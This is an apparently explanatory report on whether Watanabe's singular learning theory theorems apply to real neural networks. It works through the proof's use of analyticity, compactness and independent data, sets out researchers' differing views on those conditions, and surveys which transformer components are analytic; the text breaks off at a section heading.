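# Do Watanabe's theorems apply to real neural networks? Analyticity, compactness and independent data

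## What the theorems say and where the proof uses each condition

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings describe the same probability distribution. Sumio Watanabe founded it at the end of the 1990s. Its main results describe how a Bayesian learner's evidence and prediction error change as data accumulates. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over parameters and reweights it according to how well each parameter setting predicts the data. The evidence is the probability that the model and prior together give to the data.

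Neural networks are the best-known singular models. Exchanging two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, and when a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the function. Textbook statistics assumes instead that there is a single best parameter and that the loss curves upward around it in every direction. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, lists neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models among the exceptions, and adds that a model designed to extract hidden structure naturally becomes singular.

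The learning coefficient, the theory's central number, has since come into use in deep learning. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated a local version of it for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Such estimates may be useful whether or not these networks meet the conditions under which Watanabe proved his theorems. To judge whether they do, one has to know what each condition does in the proof.

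### The setting and a small example

Data points X_1, …, X_n are drawn independently from an unknown target distribution q. The model is a family of densities p(x|w), where the parameter w is a vector of d real numbers that lies in a set W. The prior density is φ(w), and the posterior density is proportional to φ(w) times the product of the p(X_i|w).

Write L(w) for the expected loss, minus the mean of log p(X|w) under q, and L_n(w) for the same average over the n observed points. Let w0 be a parameter with the lowest expected loss. The excess loss is then

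K(w) = L(w) − L(w0),

which is never negative, and the optimal set W0 consists of all w with K(w) = 0. If some parameter reproduces q exactly, the target is realizable, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the model. A model is regular when W0 is one point and the Hessian of K there (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite. Every other model is singular.

Here is about the smallest singular model there is. It has two parameters, a and b, both between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior on that square. It predicts a single number y, normally distributed with mean ab and variance 1/2. One can think of a as a weight into a hidden unit and b as the weight out of it. Suppose the true mean is 0. The log density ratio for one observation is

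f(y; a, b) = (y − ab)² − y² = a²b² − 2aby,

and since y averages to zero, K = a²b². The optimal set is the two edges a = 0 and b = 0. At the corner where they meet, every second derivative of K vanishes, so no quadratic approximation is of any use.

How much of the square has K below a small ε? The condition is ab ≤ √ε. When a is below √ε, every b qualifies, which contributes an area of √ε. When a lies between √ε and 1, b can go up to √ε/a, and integrating that over a contributes √ε · log(1/√ε). In total

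V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

In general, V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold, and the integer m is its multiplicity. The singular model has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with K = a² + b² on the same square has V(ε) = πε/4, so λ = 1 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the near-optimal region covers 5.6% of the square in the singular model and about 0.008% in the regular one.

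(By symmetry the fractions are the same on the larger square where a and b run from −1 to 1. There W0 is a cross through the interior, which fits Watanabe's 2012 setting better, since he assumes that at least one optimum lies in the interior of W.)

### The two theorems

The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the evidence:

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w) dw.

The first theorem gives its growth:

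F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The term nL_n(w0) is the loss of the best parameter on this sample, and the terms after it are the additional loss from not knowing that parameter in advance. For regular models, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, (1/2) log n per parameter. For singular models, λ is at most d/2 whenever the prior density is positive at an interior optimum, so the log n penalty is no larger than for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

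The second theorem concerns the generalization error G_n, the expected excess loss on new data of the prediction averaged over the posterior. Its mean over training samples is

E(G_n) = λ/n + o(1/n).

So the two-parameter example has an expected error near 1/(2n), compared with 1/n for a regular model with two parameters. Both theorems apply to a fixed model as n goes to infinity.

The zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw gives a second definition of λ. The integral converges when z has positive real part, and if K is analytic, ζ extends to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m. In the example, ζ(z) = 1/(2z+1)², which has a double pole at −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, in agreement with the volume calculation.

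Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that ζ is the Mellin transform of the density of V, the integral of t^z against V′(t). A term t^(λ−1)(log 1/t)^(m−1) in V′ gives ζ a pole of order m at −λ, and the inverse transform recovers the term from the pole. In the example, V′(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t), and its transform is ¼/(z + ½)², the same function as before. The zeta-function and volume definitions are therefore equivalent for analytic K. They may not be for an arbitrary K, because ζ may not extend past its first singularity and V may not follow a power law. In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, Watanabe (2022) also states the zeta-function definition for piecewise analytic losses. He gives the volume definition as the limit of log V(ε) / log ε as ε goes to 0, and notes that λ does not depend on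 the prior as long as its density is positive and finite on W0.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient at a parameter setting is defined like the global one, but with the volume, or the zeta integral, restricted to a small neighbourhood of that setting. Its value is the same for any small enough neighbourhood. Graziani (2026) states in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* that the global pair (λ, m) is the minimum of the local pairs over the optimal set, where pairs are ordered by smaller λ first and then, for equal λ, by larger m.

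In the running example, K is about a²/4 near the point a = 0, b = 1/2, so the local volume shrinks like √ε with no logarithm, and the local pair is (1/2, 1). At the corner, the local pair is (1/2, 2). The global multiplicity therefore comes from the corner, even though it is a single point on a long optimal set.

The local λ can also vary. Graziani considers a network with one input, one hidden unit and the activation x^r with r ≥ 2, so that its output is b·a^r·x^r. If the target is zero, K is proportional to b²a^(2r). The local coefficient is 1/2 where b = 0 and a is not zero, but 1/(2r) wherever a = 0, which is also the global value. If the target is instead a nonzero function that the network reaches in the interior of W, λ is 1/2, so the learning coefficient depends on the target as well as the architecture.

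A trained network seldom reaches the lowest loss its architecture allows. The definition of λ also applies at any local minimum w* of the expected loss, if the excess loss is measured from L(w*). Urdshals and colleagues point out that λ can then differ between minima, and that the penalty on a minimum w* is, to leading order, nL(w*) + λ(w*) log n. When n is small, the posterior can favor a less accurate solution with a small λ. As n grows, the first term dominates and the posterior moves to a more accurate solution with a larger λ.

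### The conditions as Watanabe states them

Watanabe has stated the conditions several times, with small differences. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, groups them into two "fundamental conditions", which Troiani and Murfet (2026) restate in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) comments on them more fully. The combined list is as follows.

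Fundamental condition I concerns the log density ratio f(x, w) = log(q(x)/p(x|w)):

- As a function of w, f is analytic with values in L^s(q), the space of functions of x whose s-th power has a finite mean under q. It extends in this sense to an open set of complex parameters that contains W.
- The largest value of |f(x, w)| over that complex set, call it M(x), also has a finite s-th moment.
- For some small t > 0, the integral of M(x)²Q(x) is finite, where Q(x) is the highest density that any parameter with K(w) ≤ t gives to x.

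Fundamental condition II concerns W and the prior:

- W is compact (bounded and containing its boundary), has a non-empty interior, and is the solution set of finitely many inequalities between analytic functions.
- The prior density is a product of a positive smooth function and a non-negative analytic one.

The last two assumptions are that the data are independent and identically distributed, and that the target either is realizable, as in the 2007 paper, or satisfies the weaker requirement that Watanabe adopted in his 2018 book, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*. This requirement, called relatively finite variance, is that there is a constant c such that E(f(X, w)²) ≤ c·K(w) for every w, where f is now measured against the best parameter w0 instead of against q. It always holds for realizable targets and for regular ones, but can fail for a target that is neither.

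The index s differs between statements. Troiani and Murfet state the free energy theorem with s ≥ 2. Watanabe's 2007 paper assumes s ≥ 6, which he needs for the expansion of the generalization error. Troiani and Murfet also state explicitly that the prior must give positive mass to the parameters with 0 < K(w) ≤ ε, for every ε > 0. Otherwise the zeta function has no pole to define λ.

Drton and Plummer remark in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) that the parameter space must be assumed compact only when the set of optimal parameters is not already compact.

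The phrase "with values in L^s(q)" makes the condition much stronger than analyticity at each data point, because the condition then depends on the input distribution as well as the network. A single tanh unit, tanh(wx), with Gaussian inputs x shows the difference. For any fixed x, this is an analytic function of w. But at an imaginary parameter w = iη it equals i·tan(ηx), and the square of the tangent has an infinite mean under a Gaussian for any nonzero η, however small, because a Gaussian input can always land near a pole. So a tanh regression with Gaussian inputs fails the condition as written at w = 0. With bounded inputs it passes, since η can be made small enough to keep every ηx away from the poles.

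### First half of the proof: the volume of K

Pull the best parameter's loss out of the evidence and what is left is

∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw, where K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w0).

The theorem describes how fast this integral shrinks. Without sampling noise, K_n would equal K, and the integral would be ∫ e^(−nt) V′(t) dt. Only parameters with K up to roughly 1/n would contribute, so the integral would be about V(1/n), which is n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) up to a constant. Minus the logarithm of that is λ log n − (m−1) log log n. This expression already contains all the geometry in the theorem, and the rest of this half of the proof shows that V behaves as claimed.

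Step one is resolution of singularities. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that for any analytic K there is a change of coordinates w = g(u), defined patch by patch, after which K is a plain product of powers:

K(g(u)) = u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d).

In the same coordinates, the prior density times the Jacobian of g (the factor by which g stretches volume) becomes a positive function times |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. The exponents k_j and h_j are non-negative integers. To leading order, the zeta integral over a patch then splits into one-dimensional integrals, and each coordinate with k_j > 0 contributes a factor 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1), which has a pole at z = −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). So λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all such coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it within one patch. The function a²b² needs no resolution. Both k's are 1 and both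 h's are 0, so each coordinate gives 1/2, and therefore λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

A case that does need work is K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which Watanabe takes from a neural network with three parameters. In one of his four patches the substitution is a = u, b = v, c = uv(vs − 1). Then ab + c = uv²s, and

K = u²v⁴(1 + s²), with Jacobian |uv²|.

The coordinate u gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and v gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other patch has a smaller value, so λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three parameters.

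The proof uses the analyticity of K in this step, because Hironaka's theorem is about analytic functions. Watanabe applies the theorem to the product of K, ε − K, the analytic factor of the prior and all the functions that define the boundary of W, so that a single change of coordinates brings each of them into product form. This is why the list requires the prior factor and the boundary functions to be analytic, not merely smooth.

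The second step uses the compactness of the parameter set. The map g is proper, meaning that the preimage of a compact set is compact, so finitely many patches cover the preimage of the parameter set. The integral is then a finite sum with a definite smallest exponent. With infinitely many patches, the exponents could decrease without reaching a minimum, or the constants in front could add up to infinity.

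Compactness also lets the proof neglect parameters far from W0. A continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum, so outside any neighbourhood of W0 the excess loss K stays above some positive number κ. That region therefore contributes at most about e^(−nκ), which is negligible compared with a power of n. If W were unbounded, K could approach zero as the weights go to infinity. The argument also needs a bound on the sampling error in nK_n that holds for all w at once. This error is of order √n, so once it is bounded in this way, it is too small to offset nκ when n is large.

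### Second half: the sampling noise

The learner sees K_n and not K. Write f for the log ratio against the best parameter. The difference between the two functions can then be put in the form

K_n(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) · ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n(w) is n^(−1/2) times the sum over data points of (K(w) − f(X_i, w))/√K(w). Away from W0 this is an ordinary rescaled sum of independent terms. On W0 it is 0/0, and the posterior concentrates exactly there.

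The problem occurs even in a regular model. Let y be a normally distributed point in the plane with mean w and variance 1/2 in each direction, and let the true mean be 0. Then K = |w|² and f = |w|² − 2w·y, so the term for one data point is 2y·w/|w|. This term has no limit as w approaches 0, because its value depends on the direction of approach.

Step three removes the ambiguity by division. In the resolved coordinates the square root of K is, up to sign, u^k, shorthand for u_1^(k_1) ⋯ u_d^(k_d). Relatively finite variance bounds the mean square of f by a multiple of K, so f has to vanish on W0 at least as fast as u^k does. Because f is analytic, one can then factor it:

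f(x, g(u)) = u^k · a(x, u),

with a(x, u) again analytic in u. In the plane example the new coordinates include the direction of w as a coordinate of its own, and the problem disappears. In the a²b² example the factorization is visible to the naked eye, f = ab · (ab − 2y).

Here the proof uses relatively finite variance to make f small enough to divide, and analyticity with values in L²(q) to make the quotient a square-integrable function of the data. Analyticity of the average K alone would not be enough, because the proof factors the individual log ratios. If relatively finite variance fails, f can fluctuate from example to example at an optimum where its mean is zero, and the noise there is no longer bounded. This problem comes up again later in the report, with unrealizable targets.

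Step four is a central limit theorem. After the division,

ξ_n(u) = n^(−1/2) Σ (u^k − a(X_i, u)),

a sum of independent, identically distributed terms with mean zero, well defined on W0 and off it. At each fixed u it converges to a normal variable. The proof needs more than that, namely convergence of the whole random function, uniformly over the compact set of u, to a Gaussian process. The moment conditions on f, compactness and i.i.d. data all go into this. Watanabe then arrives at

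∫ exp(−nK_n) φ dw ≈ n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) · ∫∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t·ξ_n(u)) dt du*,

where du* is a fixed measure concentrated on the resolved optimal set. The power of n and the power of log n come from the first half of the proof unchanged. The sample affects only the double integral, which converges in distribution and so disappears into O_p(1).

In the running example one can carry all of this out by hand. There ξ_n is 2/√n times the sum of the observations, which is exactly normal with variance 2. The product c = ab of two uniform variables has density log(1/c), so the integral is

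∫ log(1/c) · exp(−nc² + √n·c·ξ_n) dc, for c from 0 to 1.

Substitute s = √n·c, and log(1/c) becomes ½ log n − log s, in which the first part dominates. The result is

F_n − nL_n(w0) = ½ log n − log log n + log 2 − log ∫ exp(−s² + sξ_n) ds + o_p(1),

with the last integral running from 0 to infinity. The learning coefficient 1/2 and the multiplicity 2 are in their places, and the data appear in one bounded term.

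An identity links the theorem about G_n to this one. The probability that a Bayesian learner gives to the next data point is the ratio of two successive evidences, so the loss on that point is F_(n+1) − F_n. Taking expectations and subtracting L(w0) gives a leading term of λ log(n+1) − λ log n, or about λ/n. The identity holds for any sequence of data, but its mean is the expected loss on new data only if the next point comes from the same q, independently of the earlier ones. This is a second, separate use of the i.i.d. assumption.

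Watanabe expands the predictive loss directly, because differencing an asymptotic formula would not prove the result. A remainder that tends to zero could still change by more than 1/n from one step to the next. The 1/n term in this expansion contains λ and two random quantities, one added and one subtracted. Integration by parts over the Gaussian process shows that their means are equal, so only λ remains in expectation.

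The same differencing gives a rough idea of how slowly the limit is approached. The log log n term suggests a correction of −(m−1)/(n log n). In the a²b² example, the size of this correction is more than a quarter of the leading term 1/(2n) at n = 1,000, and still about a seventh at n = 1,000,000.

### Why the two halves matter separately

Apart from the uniform noise bound in step two, the first half of the proof is deterministic, depending only on K, φ and W and using no data or limit theorem. Urdshals and colleagues state its conclusion for any non-negative analytic function on W: the volume of the region where the function is below ε behaves like a constant times ε^λ(−log ε)^(m−1). *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact local coefficient of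 a polynomial in two variables without sampling.

The second half of the proof deals with noise. It shows that the results about the geometry of K still hold when a learner has access only to K_n. A violated condition can invalidate one half without affecting the other. Dependence between training examples doesn't change the volume of the region where K is small, so λ still exists and measures the same thing, but step four no longer follows and the link from λ to F_n needs a new proof. A kink in the activation function can make the log ratio non-analytic for individual examples while the average over examples remains well behaved, in which case step three fails while step one still holds. An unbounded W can invalidate both halves. A report that "the theorems fail" for a given network could therefore refer to any of these failures.

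### What a complete check looks like

Papers that apply the theory usually just assume its conditions. The appendix to Graziani's note verifies all of them for one class of models that keeps the verification short. The networks have polynomial activations, so the map Φ from weights to the coefficients of the computed polynomial is itself polynomial. An observation is the coefficient vector Φ(w) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The a²b² model is the special case Φ = ab with σ² = 1/2.

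The parameter set W is compact and defined by finitely many polynomial inequalities, and the prior density is smooth and positive, so condition II holds by construction. The target is Φ(w0) plus noise for some w0 in W, so it is realizable.

Next comes the log ratio. Write δ(w) = Φ(w) − Φ(w0) and let ε be a standard normal vector. Expanding the squares in the Gaussian density gives

f = −(1/σ) ε·δ(w) + |δ(w)|²/(2σ²).

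This is a polynomial in w whose coefficients are constants or coordinates of ε. Gaussian variables have finite moments of every order, so f extends to all complex w with values in L^s(q) for every finite s, which is more than the analyticity condition requires. To bound the largest value of |f|, let D be the maximum of |δ| over W, which is finite because W is compact. Then |f| is at most (D/σ)|ε| + D²/(2σ²), which also has finite moments of every order.

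Taking the mean of f gives K = |δ|²/(2σ²). Taking the mean of its square gives

E(f²) = K(2 + K),

and since K is at most D²/(2σ²) on W, relatively finite variance holds with the constant c = 2 + D²/(2σ²). For the a²b² model that constant is 3. Compactness does some of the work in this line as well: on an unbounded W the factor 2 + K would have no upper limit.

This is easy in large part because the data in the observation model are noisy copies of the network's coefficients. An ordinary network is trained on input-output pairs, so δ depends on the random input x as well as on w. For polynomial activations, the coefficients of f then contain powers of x, and the moment condition becomes a requirement on the tails of the input distribution.

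## Three views of how much the conditions matter

Researchers who know the theory well disagree about how much it matters whether a real network would pass a check like Graziani's. Some treat the conditions as technicalities, while others expect violations to have mathematical consequences. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has published work with estimates of the learning coefficient, thinks repairing the conditions would not help much, because real networks are too far from the infinite-data limit for the theorems to describe them.

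### The conditions as technicalities

The ReLU activation, max(0, x), has a kink at zero, so a network that uses it need not have an analytic K. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) admit in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that it is strictly incorrect to speak of such a network's learning coefficient. They use the term anyway, partly because their estimates for small ReLU networks were close to those for smooth ones, and partly because ReLU has a smooth substitute. The SiLU activation, x/(1 + e^(−τx)), is analytic and approaches ReLU as τ grows, and networks that use it are competitive with ReLU networks on standard benchmarks. They conclude that "the non-analyticity of ReLU is probably not fundamental".

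This is a good argument about deep learning in general. If smooth networks learn as well as kinked ones, the kink can't be what makes deep learning work, and a theory of smooth networks could still explain why both succeed.

It is weaker as a claim about the λ of a particular ReLU network. Take a single parameter w with K(w) = |w|. K is below ε on an interval of length 2ε, so λ = 1. The analytic function √(w² + δ²) − δ never differs from |w| by more than δ, but close to zero it looks like w²/(2δ), so its λ is 1/2, however small δ is. A learner with far fewer than 1/δ data points could not tell the two apart. The substitute is therefore harmless at moderate n and gives the wrong answer in the limit. (The K of a ReLU network is an average over inputs and may well be smoother than |w|, so the example shows only that closeness is not enough.)

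Jesse Hoogland (2023), in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, divides objections to the theory into those he rejects and those he accepts. His only reply to the objection about ReLU is "Idk man, seems unimportant." On activation functions in general, he argues that many universal approximation theorems, which establish that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function, do not depend on the details of the activation, and he expects the same of this theory. He also doesn't consider it a problem that training stops short of the lowest loss, since he expects most of the results to hold at other levels of the loss.

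Hoogland does accept that real targets are never realizable. He thinks the theory extends to some of them without much difficulty but does not yet extend to others. He also accepts that the Bayesian generalization error is not quite what practitioners measure. His "overall biggest source of doubt" is the link between Bayesian inference and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which adjusts the weights step by step using small batches of data.

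Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, made a related case in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He described the theory as having "sufficiently weak hypotheses to actually say non-trivial things about neural networks". He was comparing it with textbook statistics, which assumes that the Fisher information matrix (the usual measure of how much a small change in the parameters changes the model) is not degenerate. Murfet and colleagues showed that a ReLU network breaks this assumption at every nontrivial setting of its weights, which is a more serious violation than the kink in the ReLU function. Murfet was more guarded about practice, and said it remains unclear whether the theory's predictions are relevant to very large models.

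### Mathematical consequences

One reviewer, replying under Hoogland's essay, was less sure that analyticity is unimportant. The theory applies to networks with GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU, but GELU is more complicated, which probably makes λ harder to compute. Using a sequence of analytic functions that converges to ReLU also brings complications. ReLU networks also have a symmetry that is lost with a smooth substitute. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number doesn't change what the network computes. Since the theory relies on symmetries, giving one up for smoothness might not be worthwhile. The reviewer wondered whether tropical geometry, a version of algebraic geometry for piecewise linear shapes, could handle ReLU directly, but called this a wild speculation.

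Murfet and colleagues consider a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters. A regular model of that size would have λ = 10.5. When the target needs all five units, the optimal set is five-dimensional, with one dimension for each unit's rescaling. Only 16 directions then change the function, so λ is at most 8. This bound does not carry over to a SiLU network, which has no exact rescaling symmetry. When τ is large, however, the symmetry very nearly holds, and the difference would not be noticeable at small n.

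More recent work still needs analyticity. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that at any local minimum of the expected loss, the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian is at most twice the local learning coefficient λ. The proof changes coordinates so that the excess loss becomes |u|² plus a non-negative remainder that depends only on the other coordinates, where u has one coordinate for each nonzero eigenvalue. Dropping the remainder can only enlarge the region of low loss, so λ is at least half the number of coordinates in u. In the a²b² example, 2λ is 1 both at the point a = 0, b = 1/2, where the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, and at the corner, where it has none.

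They use this to derive a bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss for parameters near a global minimum, and the bound is tighter where λ is smaller. It holds no matter which algorithm found the parameters and involves no posterior, so it partly answers Hoogland's biggest doubt. But it requires an analytic loss. Muta and Imaizumi call this assumption natural and point out that GELU is analytic and widely used. Even if the assumption is reasonable, the bound is not proven for ReLU networks. Their experiment with ReLU networks did not clearly support the bound, and they leave these networks to future work.

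### The finite-data objection

Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (SLT is short for singular learning theory) starts from a case chosen to favor the theory and asks how much data the limit requires. The network has one input, 128 hidden tanh units and no biases:

f(x) = a_1 tanh(b_1 x) + ⋯ + a_128 tanh(b_128 x).

The example has 256 parameters, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the target is the zero function. If every a_i is zero, the output is zero whatever the b_i are. That leaves 128 directions in which the function changes, and Vaintrob takes λ to be half of that, 64. With Gaussian inputs the example narrowly fails Watanabe's moment condition, like the single tanh unit discussed earlier. Bounded inputs would satisfy it, and Vaintrob expects the argument to carry over to other input distributions.

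Next, Vaintrob writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are mutually uncorrelated when the input is Gaussian. The excess loss is then proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For a tanh network, the coefficients shrink quickly, roughly like e^(−c√k) for the polynomial of degree k. A learner with n data points cannot detect a squared coefficient far below 1/n, so the number of polynomials that matter grows only like (log n)². Each acts as at most one effective parameter. Vaintrob therefore expects the measured learning coefficient to grow like (log n)² and the free energy like (log n)³, where Watanabe's formula has log n. A measured learning coefficient of 64 would need about 128 detectable polynomials, which would require an astronomically large n. A sampling experiment agreed with the (log n)² growth, though Vaintrob warns that such sampling is finicky.

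However, the figure of 64 is wrong. It is the local learning coefficient at a typical optimum with all a_i = 0, where the b_i are nonzero and differ in size. The global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones, which are much smaller near b = 0. If every b_i is below ε^(1/6), then tanh(b_i x) equals b_i x up to an error of order √ε, so K is of order ε whenever the sum Σ a_i b_i is of order √ε. The restriction on the b_i leaves a share ε^(128/6) of the prior volume, and the condition on the sum multiplies this by a further ε^(1/3). Hence V(ε) is at least a constant times ε^(65/3), and λ is at most 21.7. With larger b_i and more conditions of the same kind (eleven is best), the bound falls to about 5.7.

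The limiting power law probably still holds only at an enormous n, because in the region that gives the bound of 5.7, the b_i have a size of about ε^(1/46), which is 0.64 even at ε = 10^(−9). But the claim that the measured coefficient stays far below the theoretical one fails, since the theoretical one is itself small. The example still supports Vaintrob's more general point that a formula can be correct in the limit and a poor guide at any n that anyone will ever have.

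A companion piece, Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that exact singularities are fragile. If the true mean in the a²b² example is 0.01 instead of 0, then K = (ab − 0.01)² and the optimal set is a smooth curve with no corner. With far fewer than 10,000 data points, a learner cannot tell this target from zero, so the old formula with m = 2 is still the useful one, while with far more, m = 1. The coefficient λ stays at 1/2 in both cases, because one can still trade a against b without changing the product. Vaintrob acknowledges that an architecture can have built-in symmetries of this kind, but thinks their effect is small compared with what researchers measure.

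In this example there is one threshold, and some version of the theorem works on either side of it. Vaintrob doubts that large networks behave this simply. Suppose we approximate a weight matrix from a trained network by a product of two smaller matrices. The theory makes a clear prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (its strengths along successive independent directions) are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. In real networks, most of the singular values fall off gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) for an α of about 0.3 to 0.5, so there is no gap between values that could be treated as zero and the rest. Vaintrob reports that setting the small values to zero then gives the wrong power law for the free energy, but he does not show the calculation.

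Vaintrob's other case is a network that learns addition modulo a number. A mean-field calculation, which treats each neuron's weights as an independent draw from one distribution, gives a leading term in the network's free energy that is not a rational number. Watanabe's λ is always rational, because it is a ratio of whole numbers from the resolved coordinates. Vaintrob concludes that, for realistic models, the argument that the theory is mathematically correct is "true but boring". He also concedes that worst-case estimates of this sort are often too pessimistic in practice, and asks only that people not assume the limit by default.

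Hoogland answers the finite-data objection by pointing out that language models train on trillions of tokens, which he considers much nearer to infinity than to zero. Physicists have long obtained good results for finite systems by expanding around an infinite limit, and he expects that to work here too. However, a large token count is not enough, because the theorems hold the number of parameters fixed while n grows, whereas large models have very many parameters as well as very many tokens.

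On AXRP, Murfet treats this as an empirical question. He says the theorem gives the leading terms, and that terms nobody has worked out could hide the predicted behavior even in small models. The behavior did appear in toy models, where the posterior jumped from one kind of solution to another as data accumulated. A larger test used deep linear networks, which multiply matrices together with no activation in between. Miki Aoyagi has calculated λ exactly for these networks, and Zach Furman and Edmund Lau estimated it relatively accurately with up to 100 million parameters.

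So a large number of parameters does not by itself make λ impossible to determine. This only partly answers Vaintrob, because he makes an exception for highly symmetric tasks on linear models, and Murfet himself cautions that deep linear networks are less degenerate than real ones.

Joar Skalse, another critic, accepts the conditions but argues that a model can satisfy all of them and still have its smallest λ at a complicated function. He concludes that the theorems alone do not explain why neural networks generalize.

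### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions that one can take up separately.

- Does a kink change λ, or does averaging over inputs smooth it away? If it does change λ, then the good performance of SiLU networks is no evidence about the coefficient of a ReLU network.
- Does the lowest loss lie at finite weights? Murfet and colleagues take W to be a compact neighborhood of the origin, and Vaintrob keeps the outgoing weights in check with a penalty. A network trained without any such limit may have no best parameter at all.
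- Does training resemble Bayesian updating from a fixed prior? Hoogland is unsure. Murfet notes that the prior adds only a constant to the free energy, but that this constant was not negligible at the n of his own experiments.
- Do real training data obey the limit theorems that connect K_n to K? Muta and Imaizumi, like Watanabe, assume independent draws from one distribution.
- Do measured coefficients need the theorem at all? On AXRP, Murfet said that the local learning coefficient has a sensible meaning without any link between SGD and the posterior, because it describes how the loss responds when one perturbs the weights. Vaintrob also trusts the estimator, and objects only to reading its output as the geometry of a singularity. If they are right, a failed condition changes what the number means but does not make it useless.

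## Which parts of a modern network are analytic

Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. A network is a finite chain of operations, so for any fixed input its output is analytic in the weights if every operation is analytic.

| Component | Behavior as the weights vary, for one input |
|---|---|
| GELU, SiLU, tanh, gated units such as SwiGLU | Analytic |
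| Softmax attention with a fixed mask | Analytic |
| Layer and RMS normalization with ε > 0 | Analytic, but very steep near zero |
| Layer and RMS normalization with ε = 0 | Undefined at zero |
| ReLU, max-pooling | Piecewise analytic: continuous, with kinks |
| Top-k expert routing | Discontinuous where two experts tie |
| Rounding to low precision | Piecewise constant |

### Activations and attention

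GELU is x·Φ(x), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. It is analytic, though people often group it with ReLU because the two graphs nearly coincide away from zero. Φ is an integral of e^(−t²/2), whose power series converges everywhere, and integrating that series term by term gives a power series for Φ. SiLU is also analytic, because it divides x by 1 + e^(−x), which is never zero for real x. A gated unit multiplies a linear function by one of these activations, so it is analytic too. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, is not analytic because it has the same kinks as ReLU, since max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v).

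The softmax in attention is analytic because it divides by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive. It remains analytic with a causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that a fixed mask just leaves some terms out of the sum.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for a language model, is analytic in its weights and input embeddings if its activation is analytic and its normalization layers have ε > 0. They also looked up the activations used in 18 language models, including GPT-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and every activation was analytic.

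Their main result uses the fact that an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. The difference between a transformer's internal states on two prompts is analytic in the weights, so two different prompts almost never produce the same state. The same fact applies to K, so the optimal set W0 has volume zero unless every parameter setting is optimal.

### Routing and rounding

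The survey covers only activations, but several of the 18 models, such as Mixtral-8x7B, are mixtures of experts. A layer in such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and runs only the k highest-scoring ones. If a small change in the weights makes two scores cross at the cutoff, one expert replaces another and the output jumps.

Averaging over inputs helps when they vary continuously, because a small change in the weights then reroutes only a small share of them. A language model has finitely many possible contexts, so its K can jump, although the probability of the affected contexts limits the size of each jump. But because the number of contexts is finite, any weights at which no context produces a tie have a neighborhood where the routing stays constant and the network is analytic. The local learning coefficient is therefore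 well defined at such weights, but the neighborhood may be far smaller than the region a learner explores.

Rounding the weights is worse, because the network then stays the same throughout each small cell of weight space, and K takes only finitely many values on a compact W. Once ε is below the smallest positive value of K, the volume V(ε) stops shrinking, so λ, taken literally, is 0. The free energy then has no log n penalty, as for a learner choosing from a finite list of models.

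Computers round numbers to finite precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The theorems are about the idealized network with real-valued weights, and they can describe the rounded network only while the sample size n is too small to distinguish neighboring weight values. Quantizing a model after training, as Urdshals and colleagues do, does not raise this difficulty, because the rounding perturbs an analytic network and is not part of its definition.

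### Normalization layers

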